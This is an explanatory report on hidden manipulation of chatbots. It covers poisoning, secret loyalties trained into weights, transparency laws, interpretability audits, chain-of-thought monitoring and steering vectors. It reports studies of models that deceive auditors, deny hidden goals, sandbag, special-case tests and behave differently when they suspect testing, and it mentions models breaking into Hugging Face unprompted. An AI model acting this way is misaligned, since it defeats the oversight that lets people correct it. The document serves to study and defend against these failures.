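The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites in about a third of its tests. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August found such claims in only 5% of answers. The study suggested that chatbots cited the network mainly on obscure questions that reliable sources had barely covered. If so, seeding falsehoods works best where users are least likely to find a correction. Both studies tested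 models that companies have since replaced.

### A loyalty planted from inside

An employee of the developer could act as secretly as an outsider, with much better access. They could give a model a secret loyalty, making it covertly favour a particular person or organisation. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, a secret loyalty need not depend on a fixed phrase or produce a fixed answer.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave open models of three sizes a narrow secret loyalty to one politician. They trained the models to encourage extreme, harmful actions in that politician's favour, but only when users already held extreme views that would benefit the politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, and almost never when the user lacked such views or the conversation was about a different politician.

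The researchers then audited the models using five fixed questioning techniques and an automated auditor. When the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, the fixed techniques never exposed it, and the automated auditor could not reliably tell the loyal models from normal ones. Knowing which users triggered the loyalty did not help, but knowing the politician's name did. Even then, the most successful technique worked in only 17% of attempts.

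An auditor could in principle test a model for loyalty to each possible beneficiary on a list. With 200 beneficiaries, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, she would need 200,000 conversations, and she would still miss a loyalty to anyone not on the list.

Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was, which would still give a developer a reason to investigate. But an insider might be able to keep the data away from such a check, or disguise it with a method like subliminal learning.

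The loyalty was also much harder to plant than an ordinary backdoor. It took about 60,000 conversations, while the same type of model learned a fixed trigger from fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty activated less reliably in the automated auditor's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, though a better-funded attacker might improve on that.

The experiment shows that a small team can build such a model, but there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone deploying one. The closest case is probably the line in Grok's system prompt that protected Musk and Trump, which xAI blamed on a single employee. If the employee had trained the same preference into the weights, users would have had no such line to find. Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors who can examine a model's internals may do better than those who can only question it, but they did not test this.

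## What companies publish, and what publication achieves

If the pharmacy chain had to publish its system prompt, somebody would probably soon notice the line about the house brand. Lawmakers have mostly chosen publication as their remedy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers of the most powerful models should publish their safety frameworks. But companies publish several kinds of document, and most would not contain the line about the house brand.

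### What each document can reveal

A model card describes what a model is for, how the developer tested it and how well it did. A system card also covers the product around the model, such as its filters and routers. Both can disclose that a practice exists, as Anthropic's card did with Fable 5's silent limits, but they can't show whether it affected a particular answer.

Cards also contain test scores, which customers can compare with the performance of a model from a reseller they suspect, but the comparison is unreliable if the scores are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies often leave out details others would need to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without being good at the task.

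Training data summaries describe where the text came from. California already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to a bill summary on CalMatters. The European Commission's template asks large developers to list the top 10% of the website domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Such a list could show that a drug maker's website was a major source, but it would not reveal the 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the documents were on an obscure site, the site would fall below the cut-off, and if they were on a popular one, only the site's name would be listed.

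Some developers publish the system prompts of their own chat apps. Some also publish a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how a model is supposed to act. A published prompt could expose a crude instruction like the one that protected Musk and Trump. A specification gives users something to cite when they complain about a model's behaviour. If a developer has promised that its model won't favour advertisers, it can't easily defend such favouritism as a design choice. Neither document would expose an undisclosed steering vector or a loyalty trained into the weights. Nor would either cover the pharmacy's prompt, because the pharmacy writes it, not the developer.

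Incident and threat reports describe what went wrong or who misused a model. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) gives examples from Anthropic's September 2026 report, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. These reports help expose outsiders who misuse models. Companies sometimes also report their own failures, but they usually decide when and to whom. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

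Open weights let other people run and examine a model. Auditors need them to test resellers with *API-TAIL* or to look for backdoors with Microsoft's scanner. But open weights don't reveal which model a hosting company runs or what prompt it adds, and a developer that releases them may be secretive about everything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, all influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 points out of 100 in the index by Wan and colleagues.

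Open training data would help more against outsiders. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the data behind its OLMo models and a tool that finds passages in that data matching a model's answer. An auditor could use the tool to trace a claim about a painkiller to a drug maker's pages, but not to find a preference passed to the model through lists of numbers, because the lists would contain no telltale phrase to search for.

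### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 kinds of information, with one point for each kind they disclose. In the 2025 edition, 34 points are for information about the resources used to build a model, 30 for the model and its release, and 36 for its use and effects. The researchers ask companies to submit reports, gather the information themselves when companies don't, and let companies respond to what they gathered.

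| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. The team also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Mistral lost 37 points, but the team had to gather the information for Mistral and five other companies itself, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for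 training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models and the effects of that use. On many of these subjects, Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to increase disclosure. The three companies that score highest for transparency, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A likely reason is that a business can ask questions before it signs a contract, while someone using a free app can only accept it as it is or not use it.

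The index measures how much a company discloses, and was not designed to measure exploitation or how fairly the company treats its users. The indicators closest to the practices described so far cover whether a company discloses a default system prompt, shows users the model's hidden reasoning, states how far it has quantised the model, explains how it numbers and retires versions, and keeps a change log. A company could fail all five and still score 95, though this is only how the scoring works, not a description of IBM's results. The system prompt indicator requires a company to disclose only one default prompt, for one of the ways it distributes its model. Conversely, xAI was among the lowest scorers in the year it promised to publish Grok's prompts, which are more useful than a water consumption figure for detecting biased instructions.

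### What the law requires in December 2026

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also give technical information to businesses that build on their models, and keep more detailed documentation for regulators. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

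A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that does not sign must show that it complies another way.

For the first year the European Commission could not enforce these rules. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. It may have limited capacity to check the replies to its requests,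 because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

In the same year the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not those for general-purpose models. A separate rule, in force since August, requires chatbots to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI. It doesn't require them to disclose which model is answering or what instructions it has.

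California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model. The report's required contents, listed in the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), include the release date, supported languages, intended uses, general restrictions and summaries of risk assessments. They do not include the system prompt, steering or billing.

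New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, largely follows California's SB 53 but takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which no agency has under SB 53.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
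|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Published | Summary of training content | Safety framework, transparency reports | Safety framework, transparency reports |
| Sent to government | Technical documentation on request, serious incidents | Critical incidents within 15 days, risks from internal use | Critical incidents within 72 hours, risks from internal use |
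| Who enforces it | AI Office | State attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The two state laws target "catastrophic risks", meaning certain kinds of incident that could each kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but one that deceives a customer about painkillers does not. Companies that only host or build on other developers' models are exempt, so the pharmacy chain and the resellers in the audit of shadow APIs have no duties under either law.

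Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The public gets an anonymised yearly summary, the first due in January 2027. Illinois passed an AI safety law similar to California's in mid-2026. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the Illinois law will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the findings.

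The federal government may override these laws. An executive order from December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT considers New York's and California's prime targets. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend these laws for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft from September that would also override them, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI by then, although McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that regulation might not come quickly.

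### Whether publication reduces exploitation

Publication can make cheating less profitable by raising both the chance of detection and the penalty. In the earlier example, the house-brand instruction earned the chain €200,000 a year, and a 5% chance of a €1 million penalty did not deter it. Suppose the chain has to publish its prompt and leaves the instruction out of the published version. An employee who sees the real prompt can report a definite lie, which might raise the chance of a penalty to 10%. If the fine for lying brings the total penalty to €2.5 million, the expected penalty is €250,000 and the scheme loses money.

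The effect of publication depends on somebody enforcing a large enough fine. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million under the AI Act. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject to the fine.

A published statement may also be false. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the company's compliance with its own framework, and it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who writes system prompts may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

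Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, but a large developer that breaks its own published framework can now be fined, whereas previously it might only have been embarrassed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. As for everyday exploitation, these laws don't require companies to report on it.

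Without a legal duty, companies choose what to disclose. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how this selective disclosure can unravel. The company with the best product discloses its quality, the second best does the same to avoid being mistaken for the rest, and so on, until buyers can assume that a silent company has something to hide. This requires buyers to notice the silence and to be able to trust what the other companies disclose, and neither condition holds for most chatbot users. Consistent with this, five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle of the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

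Companies can also publish more than most people will read. At two minutes a page, Fable 5's 319-page system card takes more than ten hours to read. Critics still found the passage about silent limits within hours, so ordinary users don't have to read everything if experts do. Relying on experts is much less likely to work for the prompts of several thousand shops, clinics and banks than for a famous developer's new model.

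Disclosure can backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Students estimating the value of coins are in a very different situation from customers using a pharmacy app, but a small notice that "recommendations may reflect commercial partnerships" could have a similar effect. The pharmacy chain might feel free to push its own brand harder, and customers would not know how much to discount the advice.

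Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make the most influential general criticism of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They reject the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand it and hold it to account. Of the ten limitations they list, the most relevant here is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If exposure has no consequences for the company, people learn about a practice and nothing changes. They also object that transparency puts the burden on individuals, who are expected to find the information, interpret it and act on it.

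If the customer reads the house-brand instruction in full, she can ignore the recommendation or go to another pharmacy. But going elsewhere won't help if every large chain gives its assistant a similar instruction, and she can't make her own chain remove it. A regulator could, but only if a rule forbids the practice. EU consumer law already prohibits businesses from hiding information that customers need for a purchase, so in the EU a published prompt might serve as evidence.

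Anthropic reversed its decision on Fable 5 in about two days, without any order from a regulator. Its critics were researchers and developers who understood the passage, had access to journalists and could take their work to a competitor. They had the power to act that Ananny and Crawford say transparency cannot supply, so the reversal does not contradict that argument. The case is good evidence that publication can work when such people are affected, but weak evidence that it would help the pharmacy's customer.

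### Reasons to keep things secret

Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. A developer may have spent years finding the right mixture of training data, and if it were published, a rival could copy it for free. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact trade secrets. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

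The argument for commercial secrecy is weaker for the instruction to favor the house brand. A recipe for training data is valuable because competitors don't know it, and the company loses little if customers do. An instruction like this one is commercially sensitive only because customers would object if they knew about it.

Privacy is a reason to withhold conversation logs and some training data, which can contain medical details, addresses and private messages. Anonymised statistics can replace some of this information. An outsider would still need the log itself to check an individual answer, but companies could give users the logs of their own conversations.

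Publication can also help attackers. A list of the sites a developer scrapes most can help someone decide where to plant text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem in 2023. Some public datasets for training image models are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains in those addresses had expired. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought enough expired domains for $60 to control 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images. One defence they proposed was also publishing a digital fingerprint of each original file, so that anyone downloading the dataset could detect a replacement.

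Disclosing a safeguard can also help attackers get around it. A company can reduce this risk by publishing that a filter exists and what it is for while keeping its exact rules secret. Transparency and security still conflict, but the case for secrecy then covers only the details that would help someone get past the filter. The company can give those details to a regulator in confidence, as companies do with much of the information they disclose under the AI Act, although a regulator with 36 evaluators will not be able to study all of it.

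### Who the information is for

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a company should first ask who will read a report and what decision it should inform. Investors want to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, civil society groups about harm to people, and researchers about safety and security. A benchmark result that helps a researcher may mean little to an investor. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to report on the same topics, using the same methods and on a regular schedule, so that readers can compare companies and years.

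Wallace and Allison-Hope both have an interest in the matter. Wallace works for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, whose draft recommendations on disclosure the article presents, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Much of their work concerns investors, and the recommendations cover financial, sustainability and other public reports. Their starting point is still sound, and it helps explain why so much published information does so little for users. A system card, for example, may give researchers the information they need without helping shoppers.

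The pharmacy's customer will choose a box of tablets in the next few minutes, so a yearly report would not reach her in time. The chain could instead tell her in the chat that the assistant has instructions to recommend the chain's own brand first. This would cost the chain almost nothing except the sales it makes because she doesn't know.

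## Looking inside the model

If the pharmacy's assistant favours the house brand because someone trained it to, the chain has no instruction to publish. The preference exists only in the weights, and even the developer may not know about it. Interpretability research offers a way to look for it there.

To expose an exploit, an auditor would need to find activity inside the model that corresponds to the hidden aim, trigger or instruction. Finding it would prove little by itself, because any model trained on text about pharmacies will represent house brands somehow, whether or not it favors them. The auditor would also have to show that the activity affects the answers, by changing it and checking whether the recommendations change. She would then have to show that the same thing happens in the service customers use, because a steering vector exists only on the server that adds it and can't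 be found in the stored weights. Even then, she wouldn't know who caused the preference or whether they meant to.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's internal activity. Suppose the auditor wants a probe for instructions to favour a brand. She runs the model on 1,000 questions with such an instruction in the system prompt, and on the same questions without it. Each time she records the activity at one layer, a list h of several thousand numbers. A standard statistical procedure then finds weights w and a constant b that make the score

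w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

high when the instruction is present and low when it isn't. She checks the probe on conversations she did not use to build it. After that it is very cheap to run, since it adds a few thousand multiplications to the billions the model performs for each token.

A probe detects only what its builder thought to look for, and it may have learned to detect something else. For example, if the prompts with the instruction were also longer, the probe may have learned to recognise long prompts. False alarms are also a problem when the practice is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an instruction affects one answer in 1,000, and that the probe catches 95% of affected answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 answers, it will flag 95 affected ones and 999 others, so only about 9% of its alarms will be correct.

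### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into parts that people may recognise. Single neurons rarely have one clear meaning. Models seem to store many more concepts than they have neurons, by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons at once. The autoencoder tries to recover these patterns, called features:

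f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

The first line turns the activity h into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second line tries to rebuild the original activity from the features. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σfᵢ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises active features. The penalty leaves most features at zero for any given token, which makes the few active ones easier to interpret. Setting λ too low leaves too many features active to interpret, and setting it too high removes detail from the rebuilt activity.

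The features come without names, so a researcher or another model looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and guesses what they have in common. A feature labeled "house brand" might actually respond to anything cheap.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test similar to the pharmacy's case. The researchers fine-tuned two open models to pursue hidden aims, one of which was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then looked for features that were more active when a model pursued its aim than in ordinary conversations. The features they found were on average 5 to 22 times as active, and the texts that activated them most included "Assistant: Consider Lunaria Mousse". Suppressing these features strongly enough stopped the promotion completely, which is good evidence that they caused it. But the researchers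 had trained the autoencoders on conversations in which the models were already promoting the mousse, and a real auditor would first have to find such conversations.

Autoencoders also miss some of the concepts a model represents. In 2024 Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

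### Attribution graphs

Knowing which features are active doesn't explain how they produced the output. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features involved in one output, with arrows showing how strongly each feature contributed to the next.

Calculating these arrows is difficult in an ordinary model. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out, a feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each of which responds to its input in a nonlinear way. They replace the troublesome layers with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity at one place in the model, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate what a layer does to its input, using features that are mostly inactive. The direct contribution of one feature to a later one is then a simple product:

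contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

A feature with an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to another feature contributes 1.5 to it. The researcher calculates this contribution for every pair of features, discards the weak connections and groups features that seem to mean the same thing.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers applied a method of this kind to a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The resulting graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state as an intermediate step. They reported that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only a single answer and directly describes the replacement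 model, which can differ from the original.

An attribution graph would be a roundabout way to find the line about the house brand in the pharmacy's system prompt. To draw the graph, the auditor would need everything the model received, including the prompt, where she could read the line herself. The graph would be more useful if the model's preference for the house brand came from training.

### Comparing a model before and after a change

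If the developer fine-tuned a public model before renting it out, an auditor with both versions can give them the same questions and subtract one's activity from the other's. The difference is due to the fine-tuning. A more elaborate tool, the crosscoder, joins the two lists of activity end to end and learns a single set of features for both. Some features help to rebuild the activity of both models, but the ones to investigate are those that help to rebuild the activity of only one. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that a crosscoder may be a needlessly indirect way to look for a backdoor, since the auditor is interested in the difference between the models.

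*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models with different architectures. It presents the result as a first step in an investigation, with findings that other methods must confirm.

Comparison is probably the most practical of these methods for a business that adapts an open model, because anyone can get the original. But it can't reveal a problem that the original shares. If an outsider planted a backdoor by poisoning the pre-training data, both versions would have it, and subtracting one from the other would hide it.

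### Turning activity into text

Some newer tools explain a model's internal activity in ordinary words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two extra copies of the model under study. One copy turns a piece of the model's activity into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Training rewards them for a close match, on the theory that the reconstruction can succeed only if the text contains real information about the activity.

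An explanation can still contain mistakes. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not occur in the conversation. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the transcript, but can't check a claim about the model's reasons that way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the explanations and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each piece of activity. At 300 tokens per explanation, explaining every token of a 300-token answer would take 90,000 tokens.

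An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity without seeing the text behind it. To test one, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) used 20 copies of a model that each hinted at a secret word but never named it. The researchers knew the words, so they could check the oracle's answers. But oracles can fail selectively. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers questioned eight models that denied their hidden goals. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, an oracle caught 13% to 99% of the false denials from seven of the models. It caught 18 of 282 from the eighth, which deliberately underperformed at mathematics.

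### The auditing game of 2025

The fairest way to test such tools is to hide something in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during post-training. According to the documents, one of many flaws was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these supposed flaws and to conceal its objective of doing whatever it predicted reward models would score highly.

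Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model, without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model through an API, as a paying customer could, and did not find the aim. Because only one team worked under that restriction, its failure may partly reflect skill or luck, but its disadvantage was large.

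The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and questions designed to trick the model into revealing itself. Anthropic has since explained that the interpretability tools helped auditors trace the strange behaviour to the training documents that had caused it. Hardly anyone outside a developer has its training data, so few outside auditors could use the tools this way.

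People can play the game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents play it. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and access to the training data found the aim in 13% of runs. Agents tended to stick to their first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Here too, interpretability tools and searching the training data helped most.

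Anthropic repeated the game in 2026 without giving the agent the training data. The agent found the model's aim in less than 3% of runs with older interpretability tools, and in 12% to 15% with natural language autoencoders. Even with the autoencoders, it failed in most runs, though the model's odd behaviour was not subtle.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single model is a narrow test, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of an open Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests, and some praised a user's work only if the user said they were an Anthropic researcher. The team also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

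An AI agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
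| Answers whose opening words the agent dictated | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used an extra model to generate many varied prompts, and none required looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, but they helped in one case, where the models were sceptical of AI regulation only when a user brought up specific legislation. Chat alone exposed this in one of 16 runs, and autoencoders raised that to eight. Activation oracles exposed it in 14 runs, and the best prompting tools in 15.

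The agent did poorly partly because it failed to use good evidence. One kind of model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might have followed up on this clue, so these rates may understate what auditors can now achieve.

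How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered more than the choice of tool. The agent was right about half the time on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Its success rate averaged 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned it from example conversations and had the most effective training against confessing. On those models, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat alone. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour a real hidden aim would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than those that arise in other ways.

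Auditors also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with customers. In one of Anthropic's tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, natural language autoencoders indicated that Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in conversations with real users. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it suspects it is being tested. These figures depend on the autoencoders' explanations, which are sometimes wrong, but the gap between tests and real use is too wide to dismiss.

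### Reading the model's own reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought requires no special tools. It is separate from interpretability, which measures the model's computation, whereas the chain of thought is text the model produced. Sometimes that text is very revealing, as when it exposed Grok's instruction to protect Musk and Trump.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something important. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are out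 of date, but the study established that a fluent chain of thought can omit the real reason for an answer.

The method has still been useful for catching misconduct that takes a lot of planning, because a model that needs to work through a difficult plan in writing can hardly avoid mentioning it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in the method but warned that it might be fragile. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described reading a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. In March 2026, OpenAI still found it reassuring that models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning.

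By the end of 2026, many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study did not measure how often they do this without being told.

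This decline may be a side effect of ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that making models better at predicting text, the goal of pre-training, also improves their performance without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

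Developers may be able to slow this down. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its eventual answer. Researchers had deliberately made the reasoning of three models harder to monitor, and the extra training made it easier. It is not yet known whether this would work on the largest models, or whether companies would pay for it.

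Customers often can't use the method. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers a summary of the reasoning and a count of its tokens, but not the text. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models leave the reasoning out by default. A summary written by another model could easily omit a mention of the house brand, and the customer couldn't check it against the original reasoning.

### What a clean result is worth

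How reassuring it is when an audit finds nothing depends on how often the auditor's methods detect hidden aims that exist. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and her methods never flag a model without one. If they detect 58% of hidden aims, the best average in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If they detect 22%, the average for the hardest models, it lowers the chance only to about 8%.

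Real audits are likely to be less informative than this. The agent in *AuditBench* always made ten guesses, so it would have made ten about a model with no hidden behavior, and someone would have had to rule them out. Nor could any number of clean audits prove that a model has no hidden behavior. An autoencoder that recovers 60% of the boroughs may miss the one feature that matters, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors in simpler models are undetectable even to an inspector who can read every weight.

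Nearly all methods for looking inside a model require its weights, or at least its internal activity, so outside auditors of GPT, Gemini or Claude need access from the developer they are checking. Having the weights does help when a model is hiding something. In 2025, the AI Security Institute ran a game to test ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. Auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming.

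### The same tools can steer a model

Once a researcher can find the activity behind a behaviour, she can usually change the behaviour too. Sheshadri and colleagues built their honesty vectors in a few steps. They collected pairs of prompts, one leading to an honest response and the other to a dishonest one, and recorded the model's activity at a middle layer for each. The difference between the two gave them a direction v. While the model ran, they added it to the activity for every token:

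h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. An operator could do the same with prompts that praise the house brand and prompts that praise its rivals. The researchers suppressed the features for Lunaria Mousse to stop the promotion, but someone who wanted more of it could presumably strengthen them instead.

Anthropic demonstrated this publicly in May 2024 by turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude. The chatbot mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation, and when asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. The effect was obvious at that strength, but a much smaller push towards a brand of painkiller would look like an ordinary recommendation. Two years later, Anthropic planned to use steering vectors for the silent limits in Fable 5.

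Steering has side effects. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had never been trained for, which misled the auditing agent. A poorly chosen vector may also damage an operator's answers enough for customers to complain, but the operator can test vectors on its own servers until one works smoothly. Better interpretability therefore helps operators at least as much as auditors, unless auditors get the same access.

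### Models built to be understood

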